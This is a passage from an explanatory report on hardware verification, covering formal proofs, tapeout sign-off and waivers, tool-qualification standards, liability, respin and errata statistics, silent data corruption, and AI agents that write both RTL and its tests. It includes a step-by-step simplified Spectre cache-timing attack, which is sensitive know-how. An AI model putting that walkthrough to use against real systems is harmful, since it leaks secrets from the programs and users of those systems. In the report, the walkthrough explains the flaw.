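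The proofs also relied on assumptions about the rest of the processor. The team automatically turned these assumptions into checks that ran during whole-chip simulations. When a check failed, engineers could investigate whether the assumption was wrong. The team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week because the design kept changing.

Kaivola and colleagues argue that proving only part of a block saves little testing. Engineers choose random tests to reach the situations on their list, but they also rely on those tests to reach, by chance, situations that nobody thought to list. If they stop aiming tests at listed situations that a proof covers, they may also miss some of the unlisted ones. The team therefore thought proof would save significant effort only if it covered everything that simulation checked in the block.

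### What still depended on simulation

Formal proof had not spread to whole processors. In their history of Intel's design tools, which extends past 2005, Gelsinger and colleagues write that the promise of formal verification "did not fully materialize." Equivalence checking had become routine, but simulation was still the main way to check whether the RTL did what people intended, and it used more than 80 percent of the computing resources. The Core i7 result is compatible with this account because it covered only one cluster.

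O'Leary reported that by 2016 Intel was formally verifying the arithmetic circuits in virtually all its processors and graphics designs, and that IBM, AMD and Centaur used similar methods. IBM had also applied formal methods, including equivalence checking, to about 40 parts of its server systems, exposing more than 200 flaws. Its engineers estimated that simulation would have missed 15 percent of them. In other parts of its chips, Intel mostly used a limited form of model checking that searches a set number of clock cycles for violations. This is good at finding bugs but doesn't by itself prove that none remain. Bennett and Eder's review showed that whole chips still depended heavily on simulation in 2025.

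Arithmetic suits formal proof partly because people can say exactly what the right answer is. An international standard defines how to round a quotient, and multiplication means the same thing on every chip. O'Leary calls clear and unambiguous specifications "more valuable than gold", but notes that the intended behaviour of most other circuits is described only in English text, diagrams and tables. Even for the Core i7's arithmetic, Kaivola and colleagues found that official documents sometimes left a result undefined, although older software depended on a particular answer.

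The block also needs a clear boundary. An adder's result depends on two numbers and a few settings, but a memory controller's next action may depend on what several other circuits did many cycles earlier. To verify such a circuit separately, engineers must first describe how its neighbours behave. O'Leary says the work of writing these descriptions limits the use of formal methods, and the memory-protection bug in the Core i7 shows that a block can pass verification even when its interface with a neighbour is wrong.

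Companies need people who can write the proofs and keep them up to date. By 2016 Intel's specifications and proof scripts exceeded a million lines, and the designs they described could change until a few weeks before tapeout. According to O'Leary, "The cost of verifying is less important than the cost of re-verifying." For the Pentium 4, one proof about cancelling operations in the memory unit took about three person-years. The processor's first successor had more complicated logic, which made adapting the proof impractical. Engineers used a newer tool to prove the property again in 15 person-months, and they needed less than five for the next version. Many of Intel's later arithmetic proofs built on those for the Pentium 4.

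## Sign-off and who answers for a faulty chip

Sign-off is the formal decision that the evidence for a chip design is good enough for the design to move to the next stage. Near the end of a project, that evidence includes passing tests, finished proofs, some gaps in coverage and usually a few failed checks that somebody believes are harmless. Teams sign off at several stages, but sign-off at tapeout commits the money for masks. *The ASIC Handbook* (2001), a guide to designing application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), or chips made for one customer or use, lists sign-off as a separate project phase, just before silicon testing.

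### A checklist with one waiver

Suppose a company is about to tape out a small network chip that contains the sixteen-place queue from earlier sections. A shortened checklist might look like this:

| Question | Evidence | Who reviews it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the RTL do what the specification says? | Test results for each entry in the verification plan | Verification lead and architect | One entry has no test |
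| Does the netlist match the RTL? | Equivalence-checking report | A logic designer who didn't run the synthesis | Pass |
| Do signals arrive in time? | Timing reports for hot, cold, fast and slow chips | Timing lead | Pass |
| Does the layout match the netlist and obey the factory's rules? | Reports from both layout checks | Layout lead, then the factory | Pass |
| Can the factory find defective copies? | Estimated share of defects that the tests detect | Test engineer | Pass |
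| Do all these reports describe the same design? | Version numbers of files and tools | Project manager | Pass |

The last question matters because a proof about last week's RTL doesn't verify this week's. NASA's guide to buying custom chips for spacecraft notes that a project can involve thousands of files and dozens of tools, and says it is essential to know precisely which tools a team used on a design.

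The missing test concerns a circuit that stops the queue's clock to save power. The plan lists "clock stops while the queue is full", but no test has reached that situation. The designer says it can't happen, because the clock stops only when the queue is empty. The verification lead asks for more than the designer's word, and a model checker proves the claim. The team then records a waiver, a decision to accept the missing check:

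| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing check | Clock stops while the queue is full |
| Reason for accepting | The situation cannot occur |
| Evidence | Model-checking proof for RTL version 41 |
| Requested by | Queue designer |
| Approved by | Verification lead and architect |
| Lapses if | Anyone changes the queue or its power-saving logic |

Ten days later another engineer saves more power by also stopping the clock when nothing has read from the queue for 1,000 cycles. The queue can now be full when the clock stops. Because of the waiver's last line, the team has to rerun the proof. It fails, so they have to write the missing test. If the record had said only "cannot occur, agreed with designer", the team might well have taped out with a waiver that was no longer true.

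Companies differ in who can stop a tapeout. Typically the lead engineer for each area can refuse to sign, and a project head or executive decides whether to wait or overrule them. The factory can also reject a layout that breaks its rules. At Intel, the chief executive now gives final approval, as the first section described.

### Criteria written a year ahead

The Pentium 4 team drew up and reviewed an extensive list of tapeout criteria more than a year ahead. Bentley writes that experience had taught Intel not to leave this until tapeout was imminent. He doesn't describe that experience, but a team that writes its checklist in the last week can fit the list to the chip it already has. When a launch date is close, everyone involved has a reason to decide that 75 percent coverage is enough.

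The team's first measure of readiness combined clock cycles simulated, coverage gained and bugs found. Each could be misleading alone. If the team finds fewer bugs each week, for example, the design may be improving, or the tests may be repetitive. Repetitive tests are a less likely explanation if coverage is still rising.

Intel also had a limited goal for the first silicon, which only had to start operating systems and run applications well enough for engineers in the laboratory to find the remaining problems. By signing off on the first tapeout, the team accepted that some faults remained and judged that more simulation was no longer the best way to find them. The engineers approved the processor for shipment ten months later, an Intel record for a new design of this kind.

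### How customers and manufacturers divided the risk

Sign-off began partly in contracts between companies. McLellan (2012) explains in *A Brief History of ASIC, part I* that in the early 1980s, firms that built computers and add-on boards knew what chips they wanted but not how to make them, while chip manufacturers had the opposite problem. The customer therefore designed the logic from the manufacturer's library of cells, simulated it and handed over a netlist. The manufacturer produced the layout, calculated the real delays and sent them back. The customer reran the simulation with these delays, then approved the prototypes, which cost tens of thousands of dollars and took a couple of months to make.

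Chip manufacturers and their customers used a simulator to determine whose fault a bad chip was. Phil Moorby, who created the Verilog language and its first simulator, describes the arrangement in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Philip Raymond “Phil” Moorby* (2013). Most manufacturers had written their own simulators, and customers leased time on the manufacturers' mainframes to run them. If a design followed the manufacturer's rules and passed the customer's tests on this "golden" simulator, the manufacturer guaranteed that the chip would meet the same specification.

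According to *Silicon Destiny* (Walker and Tersini, 1992), LSI Logic, one of the first companies in the business, bought rights to an existing simulator, TEGAS, instead of writing its own. It insisted on being able to license TEGAS to its customers. Manufacturers also competed on how well their simulators predicted the finished product. One advertisement in VLSI Systems Design (1988) promised 99 percent correlation between simulation and production.

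The guarantee covered only what the customer had thought to test. If a customer ordered the two-bit adder and wrote tests that expected 3 + 3 to give 2, a chip that gave 2 would satisfy the contract.

VLSI Technology's *Cell-Based Design Users Guide* (1988) shows how one manufacturer divided this labour in practice. Customers could leave the whole design to the company, do the logic themselves, do both logic and layout, or share every step. Under all four arrangements, the customer was responsible for defining the simulation and test patterns. A "Statement of Work" form assigned each step to the company, the customer or both, with space for signatures as each step was completed.

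The two sides held one review after logic simulation and another after layout. At the second, they went through a checklist of possible problems and a list of the data needed for tapeout. Both then signed a "Performance Approval Form", which authorised the masks and prototypes. The customer tested the prototypes and had to sign another form before mass production could begin.

The company's procedure for layout checks included something close to a waiver. The program that compared the layout with the schematic had to report zero errors, but it could not always match every connection by name, especially inside memory blocks. Engineers had to examine and understand each unmatched connection. They could not let the program guess the power and ground connections, because that could hide a short circuit between the two.

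There is little evidence on who paid for a failed chip. Moorby's guarantee implies that the manufacturer had to fix the problem if a chip behaved differently from the golden simulation, and that customers paid for a respin if their own tests had missed a design error. But this is an inference from who promised what, and individual contracts may have set other terms.

### Design rules and certified tools

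Early custom-chip makers earned most of their money from their own design tools, according to Electronic Design. Independent tool companies then had to persuade manufacturers to accept results from outside software. Moorby's employer, Gateway, wanted its fast simulator, Verilog-XL, to become the industry's golden simulator. Motorola was the first manufacturer to accept it, after insisting on several extra features. In Electronic Design's *A Look Back At Verilog*, Moorby says sign-off approval consolidated the product's market position. By April 1995, twelve manufacturers were supplying cell libraries for another independent simulator, ModelSim, according to Siemens.

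Contract factories such as TSMC now give customers a design kit for each manufacturing process. It contains the layout rules, in a file that a checking program can run, and models of how the transistors and wires behave. The factories also certify specific versions of commercial tools for each process. The tool company runs its software on the factory's test cases, and the factory checks that the results agree closely enough with its own reference. A certified timing analyser should therefore calculate delays that match the factory's models, but it will not detect that an engineer has entered the wrong clock speed.

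NASA's guide advised buyers to check the basis for such approvals. It said they should ask how the layout rules had developed as the manufacturing process matured, request evidence of verification on similar chips, and compare a tool's predicted power consumption with measurements from real samples. The layout rules need particular scrutiny because the factory writes them partly from experience, and it has little experience with a new process.

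### When a tool needs no qualification

Safety standards for aircraft and cars set out how much evidence engineers need before they rely on a tool. DO-254, the guidance for airborne electronic hardware that the American standards body RTCA published in 2000, grades hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. For each tool, the team works through questions like these:

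1. Does anyone independently check the tool's output? If so, the tool needs no further assessment.
2. If not, is the hardware critical enough to matter? The threshold is level C for tools that create part of the design and level B for tools that only check it.
3. Does the tool have a documented history of relevant use? If so, this may be sufficient.
4. If not, the team has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works correctly for the intended purpose.

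Design tools face the lower threshold because they can put faults into the hardware, whereas checking tools can only miss faults that are already there.

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, reaches a similar result by combining two judgements:

| Could a tool fault introduce a safety-related error or hide one? | Confidence that the team would prevent or catch it | Qualification |
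|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | None |
| Yes | High | None |
| Yes | Medium | Required |
| Yes | Low | Required, generally with stronger methods |

Suppose a team synthesises a controller for a car's brakes. A bug in the synthesis tool could put a wrong gate in the chip. If the team runs an equivalence checker on every netlist, it can argue that the checker would almost certainly catch the wrong gate, and that the synthesis tool therefore needs no qualification.

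The argument now depends on the equivalence checker, which could miss the wrong gate. If the only later check is a limited set of simulations, the team may have only medium confidence of catching the error, and will have to qualify the checker. A team that relies on checking a tool's output must instead justify its trust in whichever tool has no reliable check after it. The argument also fails if both tools make the same mistake in interpreting the RTL.

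Qualification is no guarantee against bugs, since the faulty Vivado place-and-route software described earlier was already certified.

Both standards also specify how independent the checkers must be. For levels A and B, DO-254 requires verification independent of the designer, which a colleague who did not design the item can provide. ISO 26262 has finer grades for its formal safety reviews. The least strict mandatory grade requires a different person, and the next requires someone from a team with a different direct superior. The strictest requires someone from another department or organisation who is also independent of those who control the project's management, resources and release. An assessment of a system in the most critical category needs a reviewer who meets the strictest grade, because that person has less to lose by delaying the launch.

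Recent guidance on AI deals mainly with AI inside the finished product. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers AI that contributes to a vehicle's safety and the software engineers use to build that AI. In November 2025 the European aviation regulator EASA proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which are meant for aviation systems rather than chip-design tools.

The older rules can still apply to an AI model that writes RTL, because they are based on what a tool's errors could do and who would catch them. Qualifying the model itself would be difficult, since its supplier may replace it within months and it may give different answers to the same request. Teams are therefore likely to rely on independent checks of its output. Equivalence checking works well for a synthesis tool, but it doesn't help if the model wrote the RTL from a prose specification, because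 there is no earlier exact description to compare the RTL with.

### Who bears the loss

In the 1980s a customer could buy cells, simulation and manufacturing from a single company that guaranteed the result. A modern chip company may buy tools from several suppliers and manufacturing from another, and none of them promises that the design is what the chip company's customers need.

Tool suppliers take on little of the risk. In the *Verilog-XL Reference*, the manual for the simulator that manufacturers had accepted for sign-off, Cadence disclaims liability for damages or costs of any kind arising from use of the manual's information. VLSI Technology accepted no responsibility for errors in its guide. These notices cover manuals, but commercial software licences also commonly exclude liability for lost profits and cap what the supplier owes. A bug in a synthesis tool could force a customer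 to respin a chip and lose months of sales, so a supplier that accepted the full risk would have to charge much more.

The chip company bears most of the loss, as Intel did when it replaced the faulty Pentiums. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors are a more recent example. In August 2024, news reports described a design flaw that threatened to delay them by months. That October, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip worked but the flaw had reduced its yield, the share of manufactured chips that are good enough to sell. TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* reports that he then said Nvidia was entirely to blame.

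Low yield is expensive even if every chip that reaches a customer works. If a wafer costs $15,000 and holds 60 chips, a yield of 80 percent gives 48 good chips at about $313 each, while a yield of 40 percent gives 24 at $625 each. These figures are illustrative, since Nvidia did not publish its own. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia changed a mask to raise the yield, and acknowledged that producing low-yielding material to meet demand had reduced its gross margins.

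TSMC, which manufactured the chips, found the flaw late in the process, according to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*. TSMC also helped fix it, heise online's *Blackwell* reports. Huang dismissed reports of tension between TSMC and Nvidia as "fake news", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. He did not blame a tool supplier or name an engineer. His statement made clear who was responsible, but not which check should have caught the flaw or who had accepted the evidence at tapeout.

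### Whether a signature adds scrutiny

VLSI Technology's procedure is evidence that sign-off can lead to additional checking. Customers who did their own layout worked with empty outlines in place of the company's cells. They checked this version before the final review, but they could not see whether one of their wires touched something inside a cell. The company then inserted the real cells and repeated the checks on the complete layout, which could reveal such a short circuit. Its engineers also printed a large plot and inspected it by eye. The mask department could not start until these checks were complete and the customer had approved, and requiring signatures made the checks harder to skip.

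Moorby's experience supports the more cynical view. Manufacturers would not accept Verilog-XL for sign-off until it could check timing the way their own simulators did. Moorby thought a simulator was the wrong tool for checking timing. Passing did not guarantee that a design would work, and he believed designers always ended up running a proper timing analyser behind the scenes. Gateway added the features anyway, "in a minimalist form just to satisfy those obligations", and they slowed the simulator down. He says that decades later nobody could work out what that part of the language was for.

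He had also left out detailed modelling of very short pulses to make the simulator faster, and Gateway did not tell its customers. Different simulators handled these pulses differently, so he doubted that any of them could be called correct. For the contract, it mattered more that both sides accepted the same simulator than that its answers were right in every detail.

Intel's threat to dismiss engineers over repeated revisions gives them a strong reason to look for faults before tapeout, but also a reason to argue afterwards that a revision was minor or that somebody else caused it. The rule is so recent that no processor designed under it from the start could have reached customers yet.

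A signature is more likely to add scrutiny if the signer can refuse without being punished for the delay and has evidence produced by someone other than the designer. The Pentium 4 team's early criteria also helped by giving reviewers something to cite when the schedule was tight. A manager who signs a hundred-page summary on the last evening accepts responsibility for the chip but is unlikely to have found any faults in it.

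## Bugs that reach silicon and customers

Most chips that pass sign-off still need another round of manufacturing, called a respin. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of participants working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning production without a respin. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024 and about 30 percent in earlier surveys. A respin usually corrects a fault before any customer has the chip, but between 2008 and 2022, Intel and AMD published more than a thousand different faults in processors already on sale.

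### The 2026 survey

Siemens EDA's survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. FPGA teams don't need respins, so Siemens EDA asks them about bugs in production instead. In 2026, 98 percent of them reported that at least one non-trivial bug had escaped into production, up from 87 percent in the company's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, but participants also blamed firmware, power, clocking, timing, safety and security. An earlier edition of the survey gives a rough idea of the mix for FPGAs, with SemiWiki listing logic errors at 53 percent, firmware at 31, clocking at 29 and signals that arrive too late at 28. The total exceeds 100 because one project can have several kinds of bug.

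Many of the logic errors may start with the specification. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says that in the 2024 survey, 70 percent of respins came from design errors caused by specification changes. He explains this as somebody misunderstanding the specification, which is a different problem from the specification changing.

### How much the figures can show

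Five percent of 320 is 16 people. With a random sample of 320, the true figure would probably be between about 3 and 7 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 14.4 percent. But the participants were not a random sample of the world's chip projects, so the result depends on who took part.

The change in how Siemens recruits participants cannot explain the whole decline. First-silicon success had already fallen from 32 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Siemens' documents are inconsistent about when the change happened. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes drawing that year's sample from industry lists, but the company wrote in its 2026 account of its methods that it had already switched to a sample provider by 2024. If the older document is right,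 the steepest proportional fall, from 14.4 to 5 percent, coincides with the change.

An especially large number of the 2026 participants worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. These complex designs probably need more respins than a simple sensor chip, so part of the fall could reflect a different mix of projects. Brian Bailey doubts that leading-edge chips explain the earlier drop to 14 percent. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, he argues that there are too few of them and that pressure to do something with AI has led other companies into mistakes. He also mentions cost-cutting as a possible cause, and acknowledges that the survey does not identify one.

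Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the most alarming figures from the 2024 survey, though that doesn't make them wrong. It had Wilson Research Group carry out the survey and left its own customer list out of the sample. However, in Flaherty's article a Siemens executive quotes the falling success rate while presenting the company's new AI verification tools.

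Respins are also a poor measure of what customers receive. The twelve versions of Intel's Sapphire Rapids fixed about 500 bugs, according to *Sapphire Rapids delays*, a forum post repeating press reports. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Schirrmeister. A company that plans for respins may send its first version to the factory early to find problems that simulation is too slow to reach. The survey would count that project as a first-silicon failure even if it went to plan.

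Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, thinks chips have become complex in a different way. They now contain many processors, run more software and have to meet more safety and security requirements. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that even when a block is correct, meets its coverage targets and passes its formal proofs, the finished product can still fail because of how its parts interact. Foster cautions that the study does not establish that any of these changes caused the fall. His explanation fits the wider range of reported faults, but the range could also have widened because the survey reached more people responsible for whole systems.

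### What published errata reveal

Chipmakers list the known faults of finished processors in documents called errata. *RemembERR*, a database of errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, began with 2,563 entries. Many described the same bug in several products, and removing duplicates left 1,128 entries, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Some bugs persisted through 11 generations of processors.

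Two researchers classified each bug by what triggers it, the mode the processor has to be in, and the visible effect. They found that 49 percent of the bugs need at least two kinds of trigger, so a test that varies one thing at a time would miss them. Changes to the processor's settings and power state were among the most common triggers. Over two-thirds of the bugs occur inside virtual machines or in a mode for managing the hardware, and many test suites do not cover either thoroughly.

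Errata lists keep growing after a product is released. AMD published its list for one processor family in December 2022, then added 15 errata in May 2023 and 23 in November 2025 (AMD, 2022). A list may be long partly because the company searches hard for bugs and publishes what it finds, so errata counts are a weak basis for comparing manufacturers.

### A counter that runs out after 1,042 days

The simplest escapes are corner cases that no test reached. In 2023 AMD warned that a core in its second-generation EPYC server processors could fail to wake from a sleep state about 1,044 days after the last restart. TechPowerUp's *Bug in AMD EPYC "Rome" Processors Puts Them to Sleep* (2023) gives an explanation that users worked out. The processor counts time in steps of 10 nanoseconds and stores the count as a 54-bit signed number, whose largest value is just under 2⁵³. The counter therefore overflows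 after

2⁵³ × 10 nanoseconds ≈ 90 million seconds ≈ 1,042.5 days

Random testing had almost no chance of finding this. The counter overflows only after about 38,000 times as many ticks as the clock cycles Intel simulated for the entire Pentium 4, and reaching that point on a finished chip would take almost three years. An engineer who realised that the limit mattered could have started the counter just below it and seen the overflow within seconds.

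### Secrets left in the cache

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, violated a security rule that processor specifications did not include. Both exploit the way a processor works ahead. When a program has to choose between two paths and the data for the choice is slow to arrive, the processor guesses and starts down one path. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, and the program's own data is unchanged. However, the discarded work may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, where it stays.

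Suppose a trusted program contains these lines:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[array[x]];
```

The check is meant to stop anyone reading past the end of `array`. Suppose also that the table's 256 entries sit in separate parts of the cache, and that an attacker can choose x and time how long each entry takes to read. The attacker can then find a secret number stored elsewhere in the program's memory, in a simple version of Spectre:

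1. Supply valid values of x until the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. Clear `length` and the table from the cache.
3. Supply an x that points far beyond the array, to a place where the program stores the secret, say 83.
4. The processor has to wait for `length`, so it guesses that the check will pass. It reads 83 and loads entry 83 of the table into the cache.
5. The processor finds that the check has failed and discards y.
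6. Time a read of each entry. Entry 83 is much faster than the others, which reveals the secret.

Meltdown let a program read the operating system's memory more directly. The affected processors blocked the access, but only after later instructions had used the forbidden data and left a trace in the cache.

A reference model would not have exposed either problem, because it calculates the values a program should end up with, and the processors got those right. Engineers would have needed a rule such as "if two runs differ only in data that a program may not read, the program must see the same results and timing in both." Checking this rule requires comparing two runs, whereas an ordinary assertion checks one. The rule also restricts timing, which specifications had mostly left open so that designers could make processors faster.

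Cryptographers had been using cache timing to recover secret keys for more than a decade, so someone could have thought of the missing rule. Even now, leaks of this kind are hard to measure consistently. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) reviewed 83 papers on such attacks and found at least one clear benchmarking flaw in 77 of them.

### Parts that work separately

The Core i7's memory-protection bug arose where two blocks met. Reusing a block can also spread a bug from one design to another. *ReFuzz* (2025) describes two versions of BOOM, an open-source processor, that reuse a module from another processor, Rocket. The module helps count completed instructions. Because of a mistake in the module, all three designs wrongly counted two instructions that deliberately interrupt a program.

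The newer version of BOOM also counted each multiplication twice. Rocket and the older BOOM used the same module but did not. Testing the module in Rocket would therefore have exposed the shared mistake but not the double counting, which depended on the design around the module.

Some faults that appear when parts are combined slow a processor down without producing wrong answers. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026) describes how engineers at Ampere, a maker of server processors, compared the speed of the RTL with a separate model and found mistakes in both. In one case, the processor dropped requests to fetch data ahead of time if it read and wrote a buffer at the same moment. Programs would still have worked, but more slowly, so a test that checked only their answers would have passed. Testing units separately removed many such problems, but the team still found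 new ones when it ran the whole core.

### Defective copies of a correct design

Factory tests also let some faulty chips through. The most worrying defects cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Google, about 5,000 in every million chips had a manufacturing defect that factory tests had missed, at least ten times the industry's target. Around 1,000 in every million could corrupt data silently. That rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer ones.

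The errors recur. When Google tested AI accelerators it knew were defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days. A training run on 10,000 accelerators might include ten such chips, which at that rate would together produce a wrong output about every four and a half days until someone found and removed them. Many of these errors might not affect the trained model.

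For one widely used type of server, Google found most of the defective machines after they had entered service:

| How Google found the defective machine | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any real work | 12% |
| Tests on machines in service or temporarily withdrawn | 29% |
| Investigation of suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

Google returns fewer than a tenth of its defective chips to the manufacturers for detailed study. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of these chips. Another 29 percent failed tests they had once passed, so they had deteriorated in use. Mitra and colleagues call these early-life failures, because they usually happen long before a chip is expected to wear out. A further 28 percent revealed gaps in the manufacturers' tests, and the manufacturers had closed about two-thirds of those gaps.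 The rest suffered damage in transit.

Longer factory tests would help, but thorough tests with real software can take hours, and manufacturers often consider more than a few minutes per chip impractical. Finding the faulty part of a chip is also difficult. *ITHICA* (2026) detected silent corruption on 100 servers by checking individual instructions as programs ran. A single test could show errors in several types of instruction, so an engineer who had tested only one type might have blamed the wrong circuit.

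### Repair after release

Manufacturers have several ways to limit the harm from a fault in chips they have already sold:

| Measure | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode update | Intel's 2023 correction for a faulty copying instruction | Cannot alter fixed circuits |
| Disabling a feature | Early fetching of data on Pentium 4 systems with several processors | Usually costs speed |
| Software workaround | Operating systems hiding their memory from programs after Meltdown | Every affected system needs the update, and some run more slowly |
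| Published erratum | AMD's warning about the 1,044-day limit | Customers have to act on it |
| Halted shipments or a recall | Intel servers with the Pentium III in 1999, and later the Itanium 2 | Expensive and disruptive |

The Pentium III, Pentium 4 and Itanium 2 examples come from the computer scientist Smruti Sarangi, who writes that makers discover tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it.

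A computer's firmware or operating system can load replacements for parts of the processor's microcode at startup. Intel used this method after Google engineers found in August 2023 that adding a redundant prefix to one copying instruction could make some processors jump to unexpected places in a program. The engineers had generated random programs, each in two forms that should behave identically, and compared the results, so they did not need to know the right answer in advance.

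Administrators can work around AMD's timer bug without new microcode, either by restarting the server before the counter overflows or by disabling the sleep state. But *RemembERR* reports that 35.9 percent of Intel's errata and 28.1 percent of AMD's came with no suggested workaround. Some of those bugs may be too minor to need one, but customers have to judge that for themselves.

### What a late bug costs

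In his 2016 slides, Intel's John O'Leary puts the cost of a bug at around $1,000 early in development, rising to $1 million and then $1 billion as the product moves towards customers. The cost rises because later fixes mean redoing more work. An early fix is an edit to the RTL, a later one requires a respin, and the last requires replacing chips that customers are using.

O'Leary's figures are round powers of ten, and the largest is for a disaster, not a typical bug that reaches customers. If each of the 1,128 bugs in *RemembERR* had cost $1 billion, Intel and AMD would have lost more than $1.1 trillion. Most published errata cost far less because they affect few users or have a cheap workaround. The Pentium division bug was an exception because Intel eventually offered every owner a replacement.

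Customers also spend time and money on defective chips. Mitra and colleagues found that a defective machine is much more expensive to detect once it is in service. Google's software engineers may spend a long time looking for a bug in their own code before anyone suspects the chip, and experts can take several months to prove that a chip is defective.

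## AI agents that write both the design and its tests

Synthesis and layout tools need an exact description as input, so people continued to turn prose specifications into RTL, test plans and expected answers. In 2025 and 2026 researchers and chip companies began giving this work to AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run a simulator, read its error messages and try again. One agent can now write both a circuit and its tests from a paragraph of specification. If the agent misunderstands the paragraph, both can contain the same mistake.

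The adoption figures from Siemens EDA's 2026 survey (82.8 percent beyond trials, 9.0 percent broadly integrated) include older machine-learning methods as well as language models, so they don't show how many teams use agents. Participants most often used AI for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. Their main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, the quality and availability of data, and trust in the results, rather than cost.

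The three big tool companies all sell AI for this work. Synopsys announced AgentEngineer in March 2025, along with a five-level scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars. Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026, claiming that it makes engineers up to ten times as productive at writing designs and tests, planning verification and fixing failures. Siemens has built AI into its Questa One verification software. The companies present these products as assistants to engineers, who set the goals and review the results. These are vendors' claims, and a productivity figure doesn't measure how many bugs the agents miss.

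### One loop from specification to coverage report

Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDV*, describe an agent that tests existing RTL. It concentrates on registers, the storage locations through which software controls a circuit. A timer, for example, might have one register for the current count and another for starting and stopping it. AgentDV receives the RTL, a prose specification and a register map, which is a machine-readable list of each register's address, starting value and permitted uses. It then works as follows:

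1. Conventional programs extract the circuit's connections and its list of registers.
2. A language model reads the specification and the list, and writes a test plan, usually with 10 to 20 items.
3. Fixed templates produce the test environment and some basic register tests. They also produce a software copy of the registers, which predicts what the circuit should return.
4. The model writes a test for each item in the plan, and AgentDV tries it out. If the test crashes, the model sees the error message and gets one more attempt. If the test runs but a register returns an unexpected value, AgentDV records a possible bug.
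5. The simulator measures coverage and lists the parts of the RTL that no test has reached. The model writes a new test aimed at one of these gaps.
6. The last step repeats up to five times, or until two rounds in a row bring no improvement.

Suppose a test writes 5 to the timer's count while the timer is stopped, then reads it back. The software copy predicts 5, and if the circuit returns 4, AgentDV reports a mismatch. The prediction comes from the register map, so the model cannot make the test pass by making up the expected value. A mistake in the map would still produce a wrong prediction.

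Goli and colleagues tried AgentDV on nine designs, from a small timer to an encryption block with almost 28,000 lines of code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a run took about 150 seconds and cost about $0.11. On average, the tests covered 74.5 percent of the lines and 88.4 percent of the branches, the points where the RTL chooses between alternatives. When the same model had to write everything in one attempt, it did not produce a working test environment for any design.

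The loop helped less when a circuit needed a long sequence of actions. To exercise one encryption block, a test has to load a key and some text, start the block, wait, and read the result. AgentDV's tests mostly read and wrote single registers, so they reached only about 37 percent of that block's lines of code with any of the three models. The coverage report showed that the tests had missed the rest, but the agent could not write a test that reached it.

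On average, 80.9 percent of the working tests passed when Claude ran them on RTL that was supposed to be correct. The failures were probably false alarms, which an engineer would have to investigate. Goli and colleagues did not report how many planted bugs the tests could find, and a test that checks very little can pass easily and still raise coverage.

*CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on planted bugs in a circuit that passes data between connections of different widths. All three repaired a version with two known faults. They then had to write tests that would expose 17 hidden faults in the same circuit without rejecting the correct design. One agent, using GPT-5.6, caught all 17, another caught one, and the third agent's tests rejected the correct design. Each agent attempted the test-writing task only once, so the results don't establish a ranking,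 but they do show that an agent's success at repairing a circuit is weak evidence that it can test one.

Agents are also beginning to trace failures to their causes. A recording of a large block's signals during simulation can exceed 10 gigabytes, far more than a language model can read. In *Back to the Future*, Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026) converted such recordings into a database that agents could search. The agents correctly answered 95.33 percent of 150 questions from engineers. They were always right about when a signal first reached a given value, but found the RTL file responsible for a signal only 87.5 percent of the time.

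### When the test repeats the designer's mistake

Suppose a specification says: "The circuit collects eight bits, one per clock cycle, and signals when the byte is complete." The architect means the signal to come in the ninth cycle, after the circuit has stored the last bit. An agent instead puts it in the eighth cycle, together with the last bit, and writes both the RTL and a test to match. The test passes, coverage reaches 100 percent, and an equivalence checker proves that the netlist matches the RTL. But the neighbouring circuit checks for the signal in the ninth cycle, when it is absent, and loses the byte.

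This is the common-mode error from the adder example, with one model in place of two engineers. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a real example of the ambiguity, a benchmark task whose specification permits either cycle although the official test accepts only the later one. The AI-written circuit failed that test, but it might well have passed if the same model had written its only test.

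A disagreement between two tests doesn't show which is right. For two other designs in the same experiment, the system's own tests, written from the specification alone, passed circuits that the official tests rejected. This time the official tests contradicted the specification, and one of them required an extra signal. Someone who knew what the circuit was for would have to decide whether to correct the specification or the official tests.

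Better knowledge of hardware languages won't necessarily prevent these mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) separates errors caused by poor knowledge of RTL from misreadings of the specification. Larger models and specialised training reduced the first kind. A model that misreads a specification would probably make the same mistake in Python.

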